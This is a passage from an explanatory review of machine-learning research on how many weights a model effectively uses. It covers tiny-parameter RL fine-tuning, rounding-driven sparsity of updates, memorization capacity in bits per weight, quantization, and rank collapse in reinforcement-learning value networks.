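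But Zeng and colleagues measured a different model, the base Qwen2.5-7B, which has no instruction tuning. Their 88.2% is that model's score before any further training, and their score after full training comes from a run that also started with the base model. The table therefore compares the original base model with an instruction-tuned model that has been trained further.

This affects the other benchmarks too. On the harder MATH-500, the table shows a rise from 64.6% to 74.6% with 13 trained numbers, but the 64.6% is again the base model's score. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives the instruction-tuned model, without this extra training, 75.5% on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The test conditions may differ, but much of the ten-point gain could be the difference between the base and instruction-tuned models. For the same reason, the paper's claim that 196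 trained numbers achieve 87% of the improvement from full training is unreliable.

The mix-up explains the 88.2% but not the 76%. It is odd for an instruction-tuned model to start 12 points below its own base model on easy problems. The prompt, the sampling method or the required answer format may have lowered its score in a way that a little training could fix. In an independent test, *How Low Can You Go* (Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues, 2026) found little room for improvement in the instruction-tuned model. Even LoRA, with tens of millions of trained numbers, raised its MATH-500 accuracy by only 2.9 points.

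The comparison between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning is more secure, since both started from the same 76%.

### Why reinforcement learning might need fewer numbers

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to how much information the model has to absorb under each method. A written solution contains the steps that matter, but also one particular choice of words, order and layout. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce all of these without distinguishing between them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes the solutions itself, and the only new information is whether each one was right, which is at most one bit per attempt. Over many attempts, the features that lead to correct answers are rewarded repeatedly, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

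This hypothesis can explain why reinforcement learning needs less capacity than supervised fine-tuning, but not why it needs so little. The GSM8K run used 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards could carry up to 90,000 bits, while thirteen 16-bit numbers hold only 208.

Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge to solve these problems and needs only a change of style, such as writing longer answers. They also mention evidence that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models responded less to small updates, barely improving with fewer than five trained numbers and reaching 85% with about 500. Among 3-billion-weight models with 100 trained numbers each, Qwen averaged 74% and Llama 60%.

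Kulkarni and colleagues used TinyLoRA with GRPO on ten models from four families and found that the gain from training only a few parameters varied widely between models. For the base model Qwen2.5-7B, training four parameters raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 6.9 points, training 256 raised it by 16.9, and training 81 million with LoRA raised it by 28.5. For Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, training up to four parameters never raised it by more than 1.9 points.

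These other models had a lot of room to improve. When Zeng and colleagues trained all the weights with reinforcement learning, GSM8K accuracy rose from 39.7% to 79.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 21.2% to 75.0% for an early Mistral-7B. So changing a handful of parameters seems to be enough only when a model can already almost do the task, as the Qwen models could.

So few numbers can be trained without gradient descent. Kulkarni and colleagues also searched by trial and error, scoring each candidate setting on 256 problems and using a statistical model of the results to choose the next one. With four numbers, this search raised Qwen2.5-7B's MATH-500 accuracy by 10.3 points, compared with 6.9 for GRPO, and used about 30% as much training computation.

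### Written reasoning makes a task smaller

The number of trainable numbers a task needs also depends on how the training answers are written. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 4B on GSM8K with 14 versions of the training answers. Some gave only the final number, while others included reasoning of various kinds. For each version, they trained LoRA at many sizes and recorded the smallest that reached a common level of training accuracy. These are some of the results:

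| Training answers | Trainable numbers needed | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final answer only | 5,246 million | 14.9% |
| Short reasoning | 3.9 million | 59.0% |
| Short reasoning with eight irrelevant steps | 1,969 million | 23.0% |
| Full reasoning from a larger Gemma model | 2.1 million | 67.5% |
| A program that computes the answer | 1.5 million | 62.8% |

(The first figure is larger than the model because LoRA at full rank trains two large matrices for every one it changes.)

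Longer answers can be easier to learn, even though they contain more text, because written reasoning divides the calculation into steps that the model can mostly do already. A model that gives only the answer has to do the whole calculation internally. The version with irrelevant steps shows that length alone doesn't help. Across the 14 versions, a lower intrinsic dimension went with higher accuracy on GSM8K and five related tests, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean that the two orderings matched perfectly. For answer length, the correlation was only 0.31.

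Prasad and colleagues also calculated how predictable each version's answers were to the model before fine-tuning. This measure predicted accuracy almost as well, with a correlation of 0.82. Training a model on text close to what it would write anyway may therefore require only a small change to the model.

These figures are far higher than TinyLoRA's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Prasad and colleagues used LoRA, which needs a number for every row and column of each matrix it changes. They trained it with supervised fine-tuning, which also needed more trained numbers in Morris and colleagues' tests. The figures are useful for comparing versions of a task, not as absolute minimums. The dimension varied by a factor of about 3,500 even though the model and the problems stayed the same.

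### Weights that keep their values

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every weight, but it doesn't always. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after each stage of training. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 6% to 15% unchanged. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were the same after more than 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

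The changed weights were spread fairly evenly over the layers and matrices, except that the normalization layers hardly changed. In the four models tested, the average rank of the changes was over 99% of the maximum. TinyLoRA's updates, by contrast, change nearly all the weights in a matrix but have a rank of at most 2.

Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether training only the changed weights would have been enough to learn the task. They trained a model normally, noted which weights had changed, then retrained the starting model on the same data, allowing only those weights to change. They did this with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and with PRIME, which rewards the model's own attempts. The restricted models did slightly better than the normally trained ones, averaging 41.9% instead of 40.3% with DPO and 72.2% instead of 69.8% with PRIME.

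The two models trained with DPO also had 94.0% of their weights in common, and the two trained with PRIME had 90.5%. Much of this overlap was guaranteed, because the weights outside the subnetwork had to match. In the PRIME run those weights made up about 80% of the model, so only around half of the weights inside the subnetwork matched. All the weights matched when Mukherjee and colleagues ignored differences of up to 0.0001, but many of the changes made by training may be smaller than that.

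As with lottery tickets, finding the subnetwork requires a full training run. More than one subnetwork is also possible. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained twice, varying only the random seed, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance.

Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning may change different fractions of a model's weights mainly because they train on different text. Mukherjee and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct solutions left 91% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged. Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model, a common way to keep a model's behaviour close to the original, made almost no difference. With the penalty, 69.8% of the weights stayed the same, compared with 68.8% without it.

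### How rounding hides small changes

Most of these unchanged weights had nonzero gradients, but the resulting updates were too small to change the stored values. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, yet about 99% kept the same stored value. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits, or between two and three decimal digits, so a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight usually disappears in rounding.

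Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02, for example, are about 0.00012 apart. A weight that starts at one of these values must move by half that distance, about 0.00006, before it rounds to the next. If each training step moves it by 0.000001, this takes about 60 steps in the same direction. Steps in opposite directions cancel, so the change will often take longer.

Training software normally keeps a second copy of the weights in a 32-bit format, which preserves changes too small to show up in bfloat16. Each step updates this copy, and the software rounds it to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model. Small changes can therefore build up until the rounded value changes. This is why only about 1% of the bfloat16 weights change in a single step, but a third or more can differ by the end of training.

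Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, measured the same updates in several formats while training a Qwen3 model with 30 billion weights:

| Number format | Weights changed per update |
| --- | --- |
| 32-bit | 99.5% |
| FP16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| FP8 | 0.07% |

Hu, Zhao and colleagues found that each update left at least 98% of bfloat16 weights unchanged in models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights. FP16 has the same number of bits as bfloat16 but uses more of them for precision, so fewer small changes are lost to rounding.

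The size of the training steps matters as much as the number format. Miahi and Belilovsky used a learning rate of 0.000003, and above about 0.000005 their reinforcement learning became unstable. Supervised fine-tuning typically uses higher learning rates, so more of its changes are large enough to survive rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite a 2025 experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers eliminated the sparsity. The extra changes didn't improve performance on the task, so the changes lost to rounding seem to have had little value.

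### A bias in where updates fall

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *The Path Not Taken* that rounding makes updates look sparse, but argue that rounding amplifies a real preference for certain weights. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two values as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is too large a tolerance for very small weights. A change from 0.0001 to 0.000105 crosses about ten bfloat16 values but would count as no change. So Zhu and colleagues first redid the count, treating a weight as unchanged only if its stored bits were identical.

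By this stricter rule, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 18.8% unchanged. The choice of rule can change the result considerably. For DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, Zhu and colleagues found 54% of the weights unchanged under the stricter rule, while Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity Curse*, reported 77% using the fixed tolerance. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate in one of their own training runs, most of the sparsity disappeared, as the rounding explanation predicts.

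Zhu and colleagues explain the remaining pattern with three effects, which they call gates:

1. The KL anchor: reinforcement learning on a model's own answers can change its output probabilities only a little at each step, even without an explicit penalty, so the weights move only a little too.
2. Model geometry: the structure of the pretrained weights steers these small steps away from the strongest singular directions, towards directions in which the loss has little curvature.
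3. Precision: bfloat16 rounding hides the smallest changes, so weights that training moves only slightly appear not to have moved at all.

To show that reinforcement learning tends to change certain weights, Zhu and colleagues compared five models that started from the same weights but were trained with different data and reinforcement learning methods. In one layer's query matrix, an average of 58% of the weights that changed in at least one of a pair of models changed in both, compared with 43% expected by chance. The changes formed stripes along certain rows and columns. When Zhu and colleagues rotated the weight matrices in a way that preserved the network's outputs, the overlap disappeared.

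Rounding alone could produce some of this overlap. Small weights need smaller changes to reach a new bfloat16 value, and models with the same starting point have the same small weights. Rotating the matrices changes which weights are small, so that test doesn't separate the two explanations either. The singular directions themselves are better evidence, because reinforcement learning rotated them less than supervised fine-tuning did. Zhu and colleagues also found that training only small weights outside the strongest directions closely followed a normal run, while training only the weights most important to those directions gave the worst results of the sets they tested.

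TinyLoRA complicates this account because it changes the weights only within their strongest singular directions. If it can improve a Qwen model this way, reinforcement learning can work within those directions, even if it avoids them when all the weights are trainable.

Separate runs also change the weights in different directions. Wu and colleagues compared the updates layer by layer in two pairs of models, each pair trained with reinforcement learning from the same starting model. The updates were almost orthogonal, meaning that the cosine of the angle between them was close to zero. This is compatible with the overlap that Zhu and colleagues found, because two runs can change the same weights in orthogonal directions. For example, if one run changes two weights by 1 and 1, and another changes them by 1 and −1, the two updates are orthogonal.

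Near-orthogonality shows that the runs had little in common beyond their starting point. It is unsurprising in itself, since two random lists of a million numbers typically have a cosine of only about 0.001. Wu and colleagues also merged the updates from different models. Standard merging methods improved on a pair of models trained by supervised fine-tuning, but for a pair trained by reinforcement learning, the result was worse than the average of the two originals. Many small changes seem to improve a model's mathematics, and they don't necessarily work together.

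### Unchanged weights are still in use

None of these measurements shows how many weights a model uses. A weight that fine-tuning leaves at 0.02 still multiplies its input by 0.02, and the fine-tuned model may depend on the result. Freezing 86% of a model's weights is therefore very different from deleting them. After pruning removes 90% of its weights, Qwen3-8B-Base solves almost no GSM8K problems, even with retraining.

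The size of the update needed to learn a task reflects how much the model lacked before fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by pretraining a RoBERTa-Base model from scratch and measuring the intrinsic dimension of six language tasks every 10,000 steps. The dimension fell steadily during pretraining, even though the number of weights stayed the same and pretraining never used the data for these tasks. It was lower for easier tasks throughout.

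## How much information does each weight store?

Pretraining makes later tasks easier because it stores a lot of information in the weights. Researchers measure this information in bits. It takes one bit to identify one of two equally likely options, and 11 bits to identify one of 2,048 equally likely tokens, because 2¹¹ is 2,048.

### Measuring storage with random data

Stored information is hard to measure with ordinary text, because a model that completes "17 × 23 =" correctly may have either memorized the answer or calculated it. Random data rule out calculation, since no item helps to predict another. If a model predicts random data better than chance, the information must come from its weights.

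The information stored in a model's weights can be measured by how much the model helps compress its training data. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, a compression program that uses the model can encode the token in about −log₂ p bits. A token drawn at random from 2,048 takes 11 bits without a model. If the trained model gives it a probability of one half, it takes 1 bit, so the other 10 bits are stored in the weights. Adding up these savings over the dataset gives the total stored. Researchers repeat the test with larger datasets until the total stops rising, then divide it by the number of parameters. The result is a lower bound on capacity, because training may not find the best way to store the data.

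### Facts about invented people

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used this approach in *Physics of Language Models* to measure how many facts a model can hold. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random name, birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender, and turned these into short biographies. There are 67,200 possible birth dates, so a birth date carries 16 bits, and a university, chosen from 300, carries about 8. Each person's attributes total 47.6 bits. The names add a few more, because the model must also learn which of 160 million possible names were used. They counted only the loss on names and attributes, not the surrounding wording.

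The models had 1 million to 500 million weights and were mostly based on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. An exposure is one appearance of a fact in training, regardless of its wording.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 exposures to each fact | 2 |
| 100 exposures to each fact | 1 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 exposures, weights then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |

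At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 100 million parameters can hold the details of almost 4 million of these people. The number of bits per parameter hardly depended on the model's depth or width, and no model stored more than 2.3. The models could also use the facts they had stored. After fine-tuning on questions about half the people, they could answer most of the same questions about the other half.

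Even models with no feed-forward layers stored about 2 bits per weight after 1,000 exposures to each fact, so attention layers can hold facts too. Mixture-of-experts models stored nearly as much per weight. One with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its weights for each token, yet an ordinary model stored only 1.3 times as much per weight, counting all the weights in both.

Poor data can leave much of this capacity unused. Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven eighths of the training text with biographies that appeared too rarely to be learned. After 100 exposures to each of the remaining biographies, the models stored a twentieth as much about those people as they did without the rare biographies. When a special token preceded each useful biography, much as a web address might identify a page from Wikipedia, the models stored half as much.

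### Random strings

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted a measure that would also work on real text, where a model can predict a sentence well without having memorized it. They compare the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of that kind of data. The unintended memorization of a text x is

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂)

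where θ is the reference model, θ̂ is the trained model, and H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, given the models after the bar. In practice, Morris and colleagues take the code length under the reference model and subtract the code length under whichever model predicts x better. If the reference model needs 100 bits for a sentence and the trained model needs 30, the trained model has memorized 70 bits of it. Capacity is the most that a model can memorize from any dataset.

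On random strings the reference model is a uniform guess, so everything the model learns about them counts as memorization. Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models for a million steps on sequences of 64 random tokens, each worth 704 bits. The largest model in their table, with 6.86 million weights, stored 25.1 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. (One caption gives the capacity of a model this size as 23.9 MB, but this must mean megabits. In megabytes it would come to 28 bits per weight, and each weight has only 16.)

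Capacity grew in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. Individual models trained in bfloat16, a 16-bit format, stored between 2.9 and 3.9 bits per weight, with an average of 3.51. Training in 32-bit numbers raised the average to 3.83, so doubling the bits used for each weight increased capacity by only 9%.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion weights can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. In a 16-bit format, its weights occupy 16 gigabytes, so the stored data would fill about 22% of the space. That figure is an average over all the weights, so it doesn't mean that 78% of them are idle. Some of the space can't hold data because many settings of the weights compute the same function.

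The number of bits also depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but trained its models on random labels, and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. Longer training may explain part of the gap between Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits and Morris and colleagues' 3.6. Morris and colleagues trained their models on each sequence more than 50,000 times near capacity, while Allen-Zhu and Li used each fact 1,000 times. The tasks also differed, because Morris and colleagues' models had to continue a random string from its beginning, while Allen-Zhu and Li's had to recall a fact from a person's name.

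### When the text exceeds the capacity

Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with web text, after carefully removing duplicates. The models memorized small datasets almost completely. As the amount of text approached a model's capacity, the model's loss on new text rose. Once the text exceeded that capacity, loss on new text fell quickly and unintended memorization declined. One explanation is that a model without room for every example has to store patterns that many examples share, and these patterns also help it predict new text.

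Measured memorization can decline without the weights holding less information, because the definition subtracts whatever the reference model also predicts. This excludes general patterns, even though they take up space. Bits per parameter measured on random data therefore describe how much a model can store, but nobody has an equally direct measure of how much of that capacity a model trained on real text uses.

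Current language models are trained on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues give the example of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could store one bit for every 520 tokens. When trained on enough text, their own models completed passages from it no more often than passages they had never seen. This result applies to the average passage in text without duplicates, and a model may still memorize a passage that appears many times.

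### Can a transformer store far more than this?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argued in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?* (October 2026) that earlier experiments had underestimated how well capacity grows. They trained models on random facts with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). Each entity had its own token, and the model had to name the object given the subject and relation. For each N, they looked for the narrowest one-layer transformer that could memorize N facts.

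The training was unusually thorough. Every step used the whole dataset, each fact could appear up to 40,000 times, and an automatic search tuned the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay. For N from 45 to 49,920, the width d that the model needed followed

d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09

Width grew with the logarithm of the number of facts, N, and a statistical test rejected a power law. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, width instead grew roughly as N^0.75. Poor training can therefore make a network's capacity look much smaller than it is.

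Each weight can hold only a limited number of facts, even though logarithmic growth seems to suggest otherwise. The largest experiment had 16,640 entities, so each object takes 14 bits to specify and the 49,920 facts take about 700,000 bits. The narrowest model that memorized them had a width of 19 and only 4,617 weights in its attention and feed-forward layers. Even with 32 bits each, these weights could hold no more than 148,000 bits.

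The rest must be in the embedding table, which has a row of d weights for every entity and relation. It grows with the number of facts, because each new entity brings three new facts:

| Facts | Width needed | Share of weights in the embedding table | Bits per weight, without the table | Bits per weight, all weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 3.3 | 25% | 1.0 | 0.72 |
| 780 | 9.0 | 68% | 5.7 | 1.80 |
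| 6,240 | 14.3 | 92% | 25.7 | 2.11 |
| 49,920 | 19.0 | 99% | 151.6 | 2.18 |

Counting every weight, the models level off at about 2.2 bits each, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. A constant number of bits per weight even predicts the logarithm. N facts with three relations involve N/3 entities, so they contain N log₂(N/3) bits, and the embedding table has about dN/3 weights. If each weight holds b bits, the table is large enough when

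d = 3 log₂(N/3) / b

With b at 2.2 and N at 49,920, this gives a width of 19.1, and the measured width was 19.0.

Basareh and colleagues also kept the number of facts at 9,216 while reducing the number of entities from 9,216 to 96 and raising the number of relations from 1 to 96. The embedding table lost most of its rows, and the width needed rose from 6 to 45. Counting all the weights, the network stored 2.2 bits per weight at one end of this range and 1.8 at the other. They didn't test adding facts while keeping the table the same size. In that case, the other layers would have to store the added facts. Those layers have about 12d² weights, where d is the width, so at a constant number of bits per weight the width would have to grow roughly as the square root of the number of facts.

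Kajitsuka and Sato proved that about √N weights are enough to memorize N facts, apart from logarithmic factors. Counting bits shows that this is possible for random facts only if each weight has more digits as N grows, but the number formats used in practice have a fixed number of digits.

Two bits per weight is a common result for stored facts, but it isn't a proven limit, and one result could point to a higher figure. OLMo-3, a newer design, memorized 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of 14.3. OLMo-3 therefore stored about 2.7 bits per weight if the model has separate tables for input and output tokens, or 5.3 if it has a single table for both.

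### Estimating the size of secret models

If the number of facts a model can recall depends on its size, one can estimate its size from its answers. Bojie Li tried this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) on models whose developers don't publish parameter counts. The test's 1,400 questions, in seven levels of obscurity, cover facts such as when a little-known institution was founded or what a rarely cited computer scientist works on. Reasoning helps little with such questions.

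The first version, from April 2026, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturgeon and Chan (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, found two serious problems. The scoring code raised negative scores to zero at each level, contrary to the paper's description. This helped small models, which guess wrongly more often, so the method exaggerated the size needed to reach a high score. About 9% of the questions were also ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which Sturgeon and Chan present as a sign that the method is unreliable, not as the model's true size. In reply, Li listed other scoring choices that gave estimates from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion and agreed that the method could not yet size closed models reliably.

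Li's revised version, from July, removes the penalty for wrong answers and 89 of the questions. It fits a line to the scores of 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of 1.48. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion weights, with a 90% prediction interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion, or a factor of about 3.2 in either direction. Both the estimate and the interval rely on extending the line beyond the largest open model.

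The estimates are so uncertain partly because a small change in score means a large change in estimated size. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.3 points higher when it could reason before answering. On Li's line, that increase makes the estimated size twelve times as large, although the weights were the same. The estimates are also too low for models that refuse to answer when unsure.

The test is more informative about models in general. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted the score better than the number active for each token, in line with Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment. Newer open models also recalled no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, and this held in all of Sturgeon and Chan's checks. Better training between 2023 and 2026 therefore seems to have done little to increase the number of rare facts stored per weight, even though models of a given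 size improved greatly at other tasks.

### How few bits are enough?

Quantization offers another way to test how much of each weight a model uses. It rounds weights to a small set of values so that each can be stored in fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, which are usually multiplied by a scale that a group of weights shares. Since a 4-bit weight can hold at most 4 bits of information, a model that still works after this rounding didn't need the extra precision of its original weights.

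Most models need only a few bits per weight to perform well. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several model families and rounding methods. Rounding the weights to 4 bits usually preserved performance, 3 bits gave mixed results depending on the task, method and model size, and 2 bits often did broad damage.

The best results come from giving some weights more bits than others. In *SelfQuant* (Zhang and Li, 2026), the model Qwen3.8-27B wrote programs that chose between 2 and 16 bits for different parts of itself. The version that changed the model's predictions least used an average of 3.88 bits per weight in the layers it compressed. It scored 80.1% on AIME mathematics competition problems, compared with 82.2% for the 16-bit model. Plain rounding to 4 bits scored 74.5%. GPTQ, which adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each rounding error, much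 as SparseGPT does for deletions, scored 79.3%.

Tests like this can miss damage to stored facts, which are among the first things that pruning harms. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) found that heavily quantized small models still wrote rare words that they could no longer define. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, rounding the weights to 4 bits removed about two thirds of the stored facts. The models held only 2 bits of information per weight, so 4 bits provided enough space, but they stored the facts in a way that depended on finer differences between weights than 4 bits can express.

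Training can avoid some of this damage if it takes the rounding into account from the start. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models on the same kind of biographies with rounded weights throughout. The table shows how much each stored, as a share of what a 16-bit model of the same size stored:

| Weights during training | 2.5M | 10M | 25M | 50M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
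| 8-bit | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4-bit | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3-bit | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Three values (−1, 0 and 1) | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

The 4-bit models with up to 25 million weights kept well over half of the capacity, compared with about a third when Allen-Zhu and Li rounded after training. The models with three-valued weights did far worse, which was hard to tell from their perplexity. At 25 million weights, the three-valued model's perplexity was only 1.6 times that of the 16-bit model, but its capacity was one-eleventh as large.

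Earlier in training, before their measured capacity collapsed, the larger three-valued models had stored much more. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to one attribute, birth month, which the models had never learned to predict. The models became confidently wrong about the month, while their other predictions hardly changed. The capacity formula adds up the loss over all of a person's attributes, so one terrible prediction can cancel the gains from several good ones. Guessing evenly among 12 months adds 3.6 bits of loss, but giving the right month a probability of one in a million adds 20. The 6% figure therefore greatly overstates how many facts the model lost.

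Changing the learning rate schedule prevented much of the collapse. The standard schedule lowers the rate gradually, so the models spent a long time at rates where the collapse tends to happen. Keeping the rate high until the last 10% of training multiplied the capacity of the three-valued models by 2.7 at 25 million weights and by 4.3 at 50 million, bringing it to about a quarter of the 16-bit level.

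### Fewer bits or fewer weights?

A developer with 16 gigabytes of memory could store 8 billion weights at 16 bits each or 32 billion at 4 bits. The second choice is better if a 4-bit weight is more than a quarter as useful as a 16-bit one. Researchers estimate this ratio by training many models and fitting a formula for the loss in which the number of weights is multiplied by a factor that depends on their precision. If the factor for 4 bits is 0.5, 32 billion 4-bit weights count as 16 billion.

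*QuEST* (2025) trained models with weights and activations as small as 1 bit. Among models that took up the same amount of memory, 4 bits worked slightly better than 3 and consistently better than any higher precision. *Quartet* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about computation and suggests that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models like Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

These factors are another kind of effective parameter count, but they can combine two effects. Rounding the weights that a model runs on limits which functions it can represent, while rounding the gradients only makes training less accurate, which more data can compensate for. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) therefore treats weight rounding as a reduction in the number of weights and gradient rounding as a reduction in the amount of data.

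### Do models trained on more data need more bits?

Two 2024 studies, by Kumar and colleagues and by Ouyang and colleagues, found that rounding the weights did more harm to models trained on more data. One might expect this if models that have learned more use more digits of each weight. If the trend continued, the rounding methods that work now would fail on future models.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, argue that the learning rate explains most of this. They rounded the weights in hundreds of saved versions of open models from different stages of training. In SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights, the damage from rounding to 4 bits rose early in training, then stayed fairly steady for about 10 trillion tokens while the learning rate was constant. It rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall near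 the end.

They then trained models with 160 million weights, lowering the learning rate after different amounts of data, from 12 billion to 100 billion tokens. Rounding did similar damage to all of them. When the learning rate instead fell throughout training, as in the schedule Kumar and colleagues had used, the damage grew with the amount of data.

The saliency formula in Optimal Brain Damage may explain why. In that formula, the increase in loss from changing a weight is proportional to the curvature, so if the curvature triples, the same rounding error raises the loss three times as much. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found that the total curvature rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, and that the damage from rounding rose at the same time. They reduced the damage by training at a higher learning rate, or by averaging the weights from several points in training instead of lowering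 the rate.

The amount of data may still matter when the rounding happens during training. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that 4-bit weights and activations hurt performance more as models trained on more tokens. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) predicts that, at low precision, adding data eventually makes a model worse, though larger models and higher precision allow more data before this happens. But a model's sensitivity to rounding is a poor measure of how much of its weights' capacity is used, because changing the learning rate can alter that sensitivity without adding much data.

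## Why do value networks in reinforcement learning lose capacity during training?

A network can also use less of its capacity as it trains. The best-known case is the value network, which estimates the future reward in a game or other task. A value network usually learns from targets that it helped to produce, so they change during training, unlike the fixed text that a language model learns to predict in pretraining. This can leave the value network's features spanning fewer and fewer directions.

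### Learning values in a three-square game

In an example game, a player moves left or right along a corridor of three squares with a door at the right-hand end. Moving right from square 3 leads through the door, earns a reward of 1 and ends the game. All other moves earn nothing, and moving left from square 1 has no effect. Later rewards count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ, here 0.9.

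The Q-function, Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the player can expect after taking action a in state s and then following a policy (a rule for choosing moves). If the player always chooses the best move afterwards, moving right is worth 1 from square 3, 0.9 from square 2 and 0.81 from square 1. Moving left from square 3 is worth 0.81, because the door is then two more moves away. A player who knows these values can play perfectly by always picking the move with the highest value.

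Atari video games have far too many possible screens for a table of values, so a neural network estimates them instead. One way to train it is to play each game to the end and use the reward that followed each move as the target. Most methods use bootstrapping instead, which needs only one move at a time. If action a in state s earned reward r and led to state s′, the target is

r + γ max Q̄(s′, a′)

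where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Q̄ is the target network, a delayed copy of the network in training. Suppose it estimates that the best move from square 3 is worth 0.8, while the main network estimates that moving right from square 2 is worth 0.5. The target for that move is 0 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The temporal-difference error, or TD error, is the gap of 0.22, and the loss is its square, 0.0484. The target is still too low, since the true value is 0.9, but it improves as the estimate for square 3 improves. Knowledge of the reward spreads backwards from the door in this way.

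The target network keeps the targets from shifting with every update. Training software refreshes it gradually or at intervals, such as every 2,000 updates. A replay buffer stores each move as a state, action, reward and next state, and training draws random samples from it. In online reinforcement learning, the system keeps playing and adding moves to the buffer, while in offline reinforcement learning it learns from a fixed dataset without playing. That dataset might contain no example of moving left from square 3. The maximum in the target would still include the network's estimate for that move, and no data would correct a wrong estimate.

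### Measuring the collapse

A value network's last step is usually linear, a weighted sum of the outputs of its last hidden layer, which are called features. If two situations have identical features, the network must give them the same value. If all the feature vectors lie along one line, the values can differ, but only in fixed proportions, so raising one changes all the others too.

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many directions the features span. They used the effective rank, or srank, of the feature matrix Φ. If its singular values in decreasing order are σ₁ to σ_d, then

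srank(Φ) = the smallest k for which (σ₁ + … + σₖ) / (σ₁ + … + σ_d) ≥ 1 − δ

with δ set to 0.01. Two sets of five singular values, each adding up to 100, show how it works:

| Singular values | Running total | srank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90, 8, 1.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 90, 98, 99.5 | 3 |
| 97, 2.2, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 97, 99.2 | 2 |

The strict rank is 5 in both cases. Because srank depends on relative sizes, it can also fall when one direction grows and the others stay the same. If the 90 in the first row became 900, the total would be 910, the first two values would make up 99.8% of it, and srank would be 2.

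Kumar and colleagues use the term "implicit under-parameterization" for a fall in srank that is a by-product of training a value network. The network still has the same number of weights, but it increasingly behaves like a smaller one.

### Results on games and simulated robots

The main offline experiments trained DQN, a standard bootstrapping method for Atari games, on moves recorded while an earlier DQN system learned to play. They usually used a random 5% of those moves, or 2.5 million. Srank changed little or rose at first, then fell. By the end, it was only 20 to 100 out of a possible 512, or about 4% to 20%. Many neurons can be active while their outputs span only a few directions, so a low srank doesn't necessarily mean that the other neurons were silent.

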